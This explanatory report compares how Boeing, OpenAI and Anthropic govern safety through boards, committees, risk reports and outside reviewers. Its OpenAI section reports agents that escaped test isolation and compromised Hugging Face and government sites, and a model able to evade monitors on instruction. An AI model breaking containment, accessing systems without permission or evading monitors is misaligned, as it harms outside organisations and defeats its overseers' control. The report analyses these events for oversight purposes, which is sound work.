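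The problem with removal records seems to have been much less visible to the board. The shareholders could cite only the annual compliance reports of 2022 and 2023, which mentioned letters of investigation and other formal FAA actions. The shareholders did not show that the board knew what those actions were about. The reports went to the Audit Committee, although the Aerospace Safety Committee received other updates on record-keeping.

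This does not prove that the directors never knew, because Zurn was judging what the shareholders had pleaded. But it is consistent with the expert panel's account, in which many concerns stayed with local managers. Missing records are also unusually hard to count. When a worker removes a part without creating a record, a dashboard has nothing to add up, so someone has to compare the aircraft with the paperwork to find the omission.

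More information might not have prevented the accident, since the FAA knew of the compliance problems and accepted corrective actions that failed. A committee of part-time directors cannot check every factory instruction, but it could ask managers to list every process in which a fault had returned after they declared it fixed. A ten-year-old problem with removing parts would have belonged near the top of that list.

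### Boeing's reforms and the evidence of improvement

Boeing says its changes after the MAX crashes were meant to strengthen safety culture across the company. Besides the board committee, it lists new safety leadership roles, stronger safety review boards, a larger anonymous reporting system and a new review of its assumptions about how pilots use the flight deck.

The committee responded faster in 2024 than the board had in 2018. It met within a day of the door-plug accident and twice more in the following week. An inspection of the Renton factory followed on 18 January, and the committee had planned for some of its members to take part. Over the next few months, Boeing paused work across its commercial production lines to address quality. Managers brought the committee the first version of a broad safety and quality plan in April, and Boeing agreed to buy Spirit in June.

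Much of the pressure on Boeing came from outside the company. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance in a special audit. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement that had spared it prosecution over the MAX. In May 2025 the two sides made a new agreement requiring Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the crash victims' families.

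Measured improvement is harder to find. In the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking their completion. This tracking will show whether Boeing has done what the panel asked, but not whether fewer aircraft leave the factory with defects. OPB (2025), an Oregon broadcaster, reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but said more remained to be done. Homendy had followed the investigation for 17 months, so her opinion is informed, but it is not a measurement.

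The figures in the committee's papers from before the accident are not encouraging, and at least one is ambiguous. The drop in Speak Up reports in 2023 could mean that employees had fewer concerns, but because many distrusted the system, it could equally mean that they had stopped using it.

Boeing's board amended the charter of its Aerospace Safety Committee in December 2025. The *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires the committee to have at least three independent directors, with relevant expertise where possible, and its remit covers certification as well as design, production and operation. Boeing's SMS will stop being voluntary in May 2027, the FAA's deadline for existing manufacturers. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that an independent panel review safety culture at Boeing's commercial aircraft division and that the findings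 feed into the new SMS.

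## How does OpenAI's board safety committee work?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing an AI model, even one that meets the company's own safety standards. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders know far less about it than about Boeing's safety committee. The chair has testified that the committee formally requested two delays. In 2026, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission, and the company paused training and postponed a model. Its public explanations of these events hardly mentioned the committee.

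### From advisers to independent directors

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, soon after two leading safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. According to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". The board gave the committee 90 days to review the company's safety processes and recommend improvements.

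Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member of the committee, so he helped review processes that he ultimately ran. When Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed the other members as Altman, four other directors and some of the company's technical experts. The committee's job was to make recommendations. In that form, it was partly a board committee and partly like an airline's safety review board, in which the chief executive sits with senior staff.

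The review ended in September 2024 with recommendations that included independent governance. Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Morris reports that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. OpenAI also promised to report regularly to the committee on how it tests current and future models and monitors them after release. The board set out the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

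In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the change for about a year. They set several conditions for not objecting, and the committee is central to them.

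### The powers that the attorneys general secured

The two states published similar terms, Delaware's in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California's in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Together they give the committee these powers:

- It oversees and reviews OpenAI's safety and security processes and practices, for both the development and the deployment of models.
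- It can require measures to reduce risk, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Under a contract between the Foundation and the company, it has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California's memorandum describes this contract, while Delaware's press release leaves it out.

The committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

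The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds matters because OpenAI writes them. If the committee could only enforce them, it could do nothing about a danger they didn't cover. Kolter also sees the committee's remit as wider than catastrophic risk. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he included the effect of chatbots on people's mental health.

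It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. Both states name halting a release as the strongest measure it can require. The committee also oversees development, so it probably could demand a pause in training, but this may depend on the contract, which is not public. The approval right is supposed to be "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalisation, but that practice is not public either.

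### What the chair can see

The safety committee's chair, Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any additional information they get about AI safety and security. This puts him on an equal footing with those directors, so if managers kept a problem from the company's board, these rights would not bring it to his attention.

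Another condition lets the Foundation ask for access to the company's research, models and employees when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this access to question engineers directly, much as European aviation inspectors talk to an airline's crews and compare what they say with the airline's minutes.

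### Who may sit on the committee

The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and is the only member who may not also be a director of the company. The other three members all sat on both boards in late 2025. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each organisation.

Within a year of the recapitalisation, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board, but that director did not have to be a member of the committee. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

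Placing the committee in the nonprofit gives it some protection from investors. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. But shareholders have no vote over the Foundation's board, so they cannot remove Kolter.

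However, the Foundation has its own financial interest. The recapitalisation gave it a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's release decisions in favour of speed. The rule about considering only the mission is meant to prevent that, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a director had followed it.

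### Kolter's testimony and Christiano's appointment

In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. In May 2026, testifying in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, he said that it had. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

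Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the committee changes decisions. But he did not publicly say which models were delayed, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. He also said the delays were "requested", which is weaker than "required". Management has apparently never openly refused the committee, so nobody knows whether the committee would prevail.

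According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano joined its board and the safety committee in September 2026 and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his government job, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

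In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that automated AI research could soon make AI far more capable very quickly, and that people could permanently lose control of it. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and called these figures subjective. He joined the board believing that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

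He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because it does much of its work in private.

The appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors, including the chair, stay off the company's board. California's slightly different version refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025.

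### How a release decision moves upward

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could contribute to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

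A release decision passes through these stages:

1. Staff test the model and record the results in a capabilities report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has reached a threshold.
3. Staff describe the protections in a safeguards report.
4. The advisory group judges whether the protections are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
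5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
6. The SSC oversees the decision.

The two reports are the basis for approval, and management has the final say within the company, as The Decoder noted when OpenAI published this version in April 2025. This version predates the recapitalisation, so it leaves out the committee's later contractual approval right. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee examines at least some models before launch.

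OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how the process worked for an especially dangerous model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later.

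OpenAI supported that judgement with test results. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In simulations that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards for that level, but it did not include any. OpenAI paused some work on Astra, moved other work to stricter controls, and said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised its safeguards when it needed them, although the framework called for standards in advance. OpenAI can reasonably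 reply that it did slow down and that it disclosed the problem before the release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a remaining risk: Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The invented airline's minutes name the chief executive as accepting the remaining risk until a fixed date. OpenAI's two September announcements do not name anyone who accepted the Astra risk, and neither mentions the SSC.

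### What happens on a schedule

Most of the steps in the framework depend on a model reaching a certain stage. Fewer happen because a date has arrived.

| Activity | When |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and safeguards reports, advisory group's recommendation, leadership's decision | Before a covered release, and during development for a Critical model |
| The SSC's final review | Before a release |
| Reports to the SSC on testing and monitoring | "Regular", with no published interval |
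| Review of the Preparedness Framework | At least once a year |
| Assessment of the Frontier Governance Framework | At least once a year |
| Meetings with California's attorney general | Quarterly for senior company managers, twice a year for the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework includes a yearly assessment, according to a summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. A careful airline would include a similar note in its minutes on "what would reopen the question".

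The annual review of the Preparedness Framework comes closest to a management review, because its purpose is to check whether the rules themselves are still good enough. OpenAI promised to review the framework and "potentially" update it, so the lack of changes between April 2025 and August 2026 does not prove that OpenAI missed a review. But the published framework still described OpenAI's old corporate structure ten months after the recapitalisation, which a careful review would probably have corrected. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

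OpenAI also says that its approach draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and that its information security programme aligns with ISO 27001. If OpenAI follows ISO 27001 closely, its executives already hold management reviews of information security, though these might not cover the risks of the models themselves.

### The committee's part in the events of 2026

The table lists the main events after Kolter's testimony, with the committee's part as far as the public record shows it.

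| Event | Who announced or explained it | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter outside systems, disclosed in July | OpenAI | Oversight of the investigation |
| Two-week pause in some training after that incident | OpenAI | None known |
| Reported break-up of the preparedness team | The Financial Times; an OpenAI spokesperson denied it | None known |
| Pause in training the most advanced models, September | OpenAI | None known |
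| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems | None known |

In the July case, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. The agents bypassed controls meant to isolate them, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

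People inside the company had seen warning signs, according to a timeline that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May, a team noticed that agents in supposedly separate tests were communicating, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. It realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

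None of these was a decision about a release, so the committee's final review would not have applied. Someone would have had to tell its members about the earlier signs, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did. Boeing's directors are supposed to learn of a significant incident within 24 hours. The attorneys general set no such deadline for OpenAI, and the company's published summary of its incident plan refers only to notifying "appropriate internal teams". A regular review of unexplained incidents might have considered the May and June signs together while there was still time to act.

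Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. After its own incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest of them on 28 August.

A second pause followed within weeks, when OpenAI disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and stopped training its most advanced models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, included a section on resuming that training with stronger defences.

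On 28 September, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour, and that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee has the power to order this kind of delay. If managers acted first, the delay reflects well on the company's internal controls but is not evidence of how well the committee works.

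The lack of any mention of the committee is only weak evidence that it stayed out of these decisions. Its two formal requests for delay also became public through testimony, months after Kolter had declined to say whether it had made any. Based on the public record, the committee may well have pressed for the September pause in private, or it may have learned of the pause after executives had decided on it.

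### The disputed preparedness team

The committee depends on the employees who assess the models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for each area all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report and that neither side disputed that the work was divided by subject.

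Whether or not the team still exists, the reorganisation affects who can see how the risks interact. A single team could notice that a model with only moderate results in two areas was more dangerous than either result suggested. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, that job falls largely to Jain, who also speaks for the company on whether a model is ready. ICAO advises airlines to keep the safety manager out of service delivery where possible to avoid such conflicts, although Jain's role is in safety, not sales. The committee's remit over "processes and practices" seems to cover the reorganisation, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee reviewed it.

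### Critics and defenders

Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two formal delays in Kolter's later testimony are at least some evidence that it has. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, was "cautiously optimistic" in 2025, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

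In September 2026, a report by Not For Private Gain, which Calvin co-wrote, found no public evidence that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Some directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. For example, D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. The report still rated OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony.

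A committee without its own analysts mostly has to accept management's account. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. This fairly describes where the technical work happens but leaves out the Foundation's duty to check that work. When Christiano joined, Taylor said his technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight.

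OpenAI has begun to accept more outside scrutiny. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If their findings went straight to the committee, its members would have technical evidence that management had not filtered.

The company also wants stricter checks earlier in a model's life. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It acknowledged that the safety arguments in these documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation. Such a rule would create a formal decision during development, where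 the July incident began, and OpenAI could require the committee's approval for that decision too.

For now, Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI's annual public report, which California requires, to explain when the committee has ordered changes or delays, what resources the committee has, and how it learned of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI could disclose all of this without publishing the committee's minutes.

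## How do Anthropic's executives, board and trust review safety?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer review the risks of the company's AI models at least every six months, whether or not a new model is about to launch. They approve a Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust elects most of the directors and can ask for an outside review, but it has to approve the report only in one unusual case. The arrangement has had two public tests. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had broken several of its own rules and changed some of them. In November 2026 outside evaluators questioned how the company had described the speed of its research, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met an important safety threshold.

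### How a Risk Report gets approved

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Before version 3.0, which dates from February 2026, the policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

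This leaves executives with fewer fixed rules and more to judge. In each Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, they must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks, and if so why. The report covers models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every model the public can use and any internal model that Anthropic thinks adds significantly to certain risks.

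The policy sets out four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen to any plans that depend on it.
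4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

Sending the criticism with the report is a sensible precaution. At the invented airline, a captain's warning about a crash had become "increased crew workload" by the time it reached the chief executive. Anthropic's directors should be able to read what staff objected to, although staff can still soften their own comments. The company must also share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had promised that version to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

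The order of the steps is less helpful to the board, because directors see the report only after the executives have approved it. Directors can still object, but they would be reopening a decision that the chief executive has made and may have begun to act on.

### Looking back at earlier decisions

Each Risk Report must also review what has happened since the last one. Anthropic has to discuss:

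- noteworthy changes in its safety measures, or departures from them, and the effect on risk;
- decisions to start using powerful new models inside the company between reports, how it made them, and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since;
- changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and any goals it missed.

The second item requires executives to judge their own past decisions with hindsight, which approving a single release does not. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, devoted less than a page in total to looking back. This isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, because there was no earlier Risk Report to look back on.

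The roadmap works much like the list of actions from earlier meetings in an ISO review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward scheme combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its results with those of the reward schemes it had run on its biological weapons filters from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Like a good corrective action, the goal had a deadline and a measure of success, but Anthropic measured the result itself and does not treat roadmap goals as hard commitments.

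### What the August 2026 report disclosed

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security content. Two of the four risk ratings had worsened, though neither rose above "low". The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

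One of the two concerned misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) in settings where the model could do great damage. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low". It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had made the change to reflect uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

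The other change came after Anthropic discovered that some of those filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. The company retroactively revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The review process worked to the extent that Anthropic corrected an earlier judgement and published the correction. But the executives had apparently approved the February report without knowing that a control was missing. An audit that tested whether the filters were on for every group of users might have found the gap sooner.

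Anthropic also had the August report reviewed by a copy of Mythos 5, one of its Claude models. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew, or left out or redacted too much of it. The model took 24 minutes and began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since the report was about the risks of Claude models. Software can search far more internal messages in that time than a director could, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer when the report is partly about whether that software is trustworthy.

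METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but needing the company's permission to publish weakens a reviewer's position. METR expected future reviews to have different terms.

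### When the board and the trust must both approve

Under the RSP, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a company's models add beyond what other companies' models already pose. Suppose Anthropic concluded that a new model could help a small group make a dangerous virus, but that a rival already sold an equally capable model. Anthropic could then argue that holding its own model back would protect almost nobody.

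The argument may sometimes be correct, but every developer in a race could make it at the same time. That is a good reason to require approval from people who do not run the business. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

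Anthropic does not appear to have announced any use of this rule. Its August ratings gave it little reason to, because a company that rates its risks as "low" does not need to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. The ratings therefore give executives some influence over whether the rule applies. A higher rating could require them to get two more approvals, so directors and trustees have good reason to examine the ratings closely even when they are not asked to approve anything.

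### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, handles reports of possible violations and decides how to interpret unclear rules. The RSO and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

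The RSO's role combines parts of two jobs that ICAO tries to keep apart. The RSO runs the safety system, as an airline's safety manager does, and can approve the operation, as an accountable executive does. One advantage is that the RSO has real authority, not just the right to advise. The disadvantage is that the same person helps write the rules, interprets them and then approves decisions under them.

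Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, holds the post, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The co-founders each own about 240 million shares and have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each stake is roughly 1.4% of the company, worth about $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its first public share sale. With a stake that large, a founder may be badly placed to judge whether to delay a profitable model, even if they care more than anyone about the company's mission.

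### Checks on whether Anthropic follows its policy

Staff can report possible violations anonymously to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic must investigate each report, correct any problem it confirms, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk.

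Including unsubstantiated reports lets directors see whether the number is changing and ask why investigators rejected so many. A quarter with no reports is harder to interpret. Boeing's directors had the same difficulty when Speak Up reports fell.

Anthropic also reviews its own implementation of the policy "regularly", with no stated interval. About once a year, it must commission a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures, but this check excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the August report came out on time, went through the right people and reached the board, without assessing whether "low" was the right rating. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

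Anthropic may review security separately. In October 2024, it described plans for an Executive Risk Council that would oversee its security programmes, follow an approach aligned with ISO 27001 and carry out periodic reviews. It called these plans non-binding. If the council follows that standard fully, its members hold management reviews much like those in clause 9.3, at least for information security.

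### The self-review of 2024

The best-documented internal review took place after the first year of the RSP. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's requirements (Anthropic, 2026).

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified the definition of the interval and lengthened it to six months |
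| It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing models' autonomy, without clearly having the right to do so | Rewrote the ambiguous rule and promised to clarify such points earlier in future |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts | Began tracking these gaps systematically |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required | Noted in the new policy that current methods could not predict such margins confidently |

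The late evaluations were probably the least important of the four lapses, since finishing tests a few days late does not make a model dangerous. The weak testing techniques matter more, because a model that seems harmless in a poor test may perform much better for a determined user. Anthropic thought that the risk of badly underestimating its models was low and that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

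In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the rule it had missed. It argued for the longer interval on the grounds that a three-month deadline made teams run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving their methods. That is plausible, and a company that learns will sometimes change bad rules. But a three-day delay is weak evidence that the deadline should be three months later. The invented airline's alert lines similarly moved up after a bad year.

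Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, because outsiders could not have found most of them. The review would be stronger evidence if someone other than the people who failed to follow the rules had judged how much the lapses mattered.

### A threshold that kept moving

The second test concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. The company worries that AI could speed up the development of better AI, which would speed up development further, until dangerous abilities arrived faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic would reach the RSP's threshold for this if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.

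"Dramatic" means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, and that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. In the policy's example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, a 9-fold improvement (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), which the developer would achieve in one year at double the rate. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because experiments still take time and computing power.

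Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The April revision clarified that the threshold refers to the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. The July revision excludes cases in which AI tools add a great deal of speed but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define in practice, and it publishes each change. But the July revision took effect only five weeks before the company reported that it had not reached the threshold.

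### What METR found in November

METR (2026) reviewed the section on this risk in Anthropic's February report and concluded in May that the evidence did not adequately support the rating of "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with questions that METR thought were poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the rating only because of other evidence that had come out since. It expected Anthropic to update the public report, so outside criticism apparently had some effect.

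METR had much better access for its next assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, it interviewed staff and examined internal measurements and test scores for unreleased models, but did not test those models itself. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes donations and accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies have given it free use of their models.

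Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As Brinsa recounts, METR's main statistical estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October, which it called a subjective estimate.

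METR could also compare the public August report with the private one. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

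The public version put Anthropic 0.03 short of a threshold with consequences, but that gap is meaningless when the estimate could be off by 0.5 or more in either direction. The wording understated how close Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then.

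Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their research. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race between developers. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement, though this is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

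### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

In early November Anthropic amended the prospectus for its first public share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR then published its findings on 5 November. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from these findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

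On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the technical report on its new Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic had written that it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

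METR's influence on the decision is hard to judge. Anthropic had signalled the decision before METR published, but METR had been questioning Anthropic's researchers since August. The share sale may also have mattered, because companies can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus and so have a strong reason to avoid optimistic wording.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. It affects the company's duties in three main ways:

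- An outside reviewer must assess any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold if the public version leaves out important information.
- Anthropic has promised particular safety work at this level, including ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical AI development that it can search for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests of its models' alignment.
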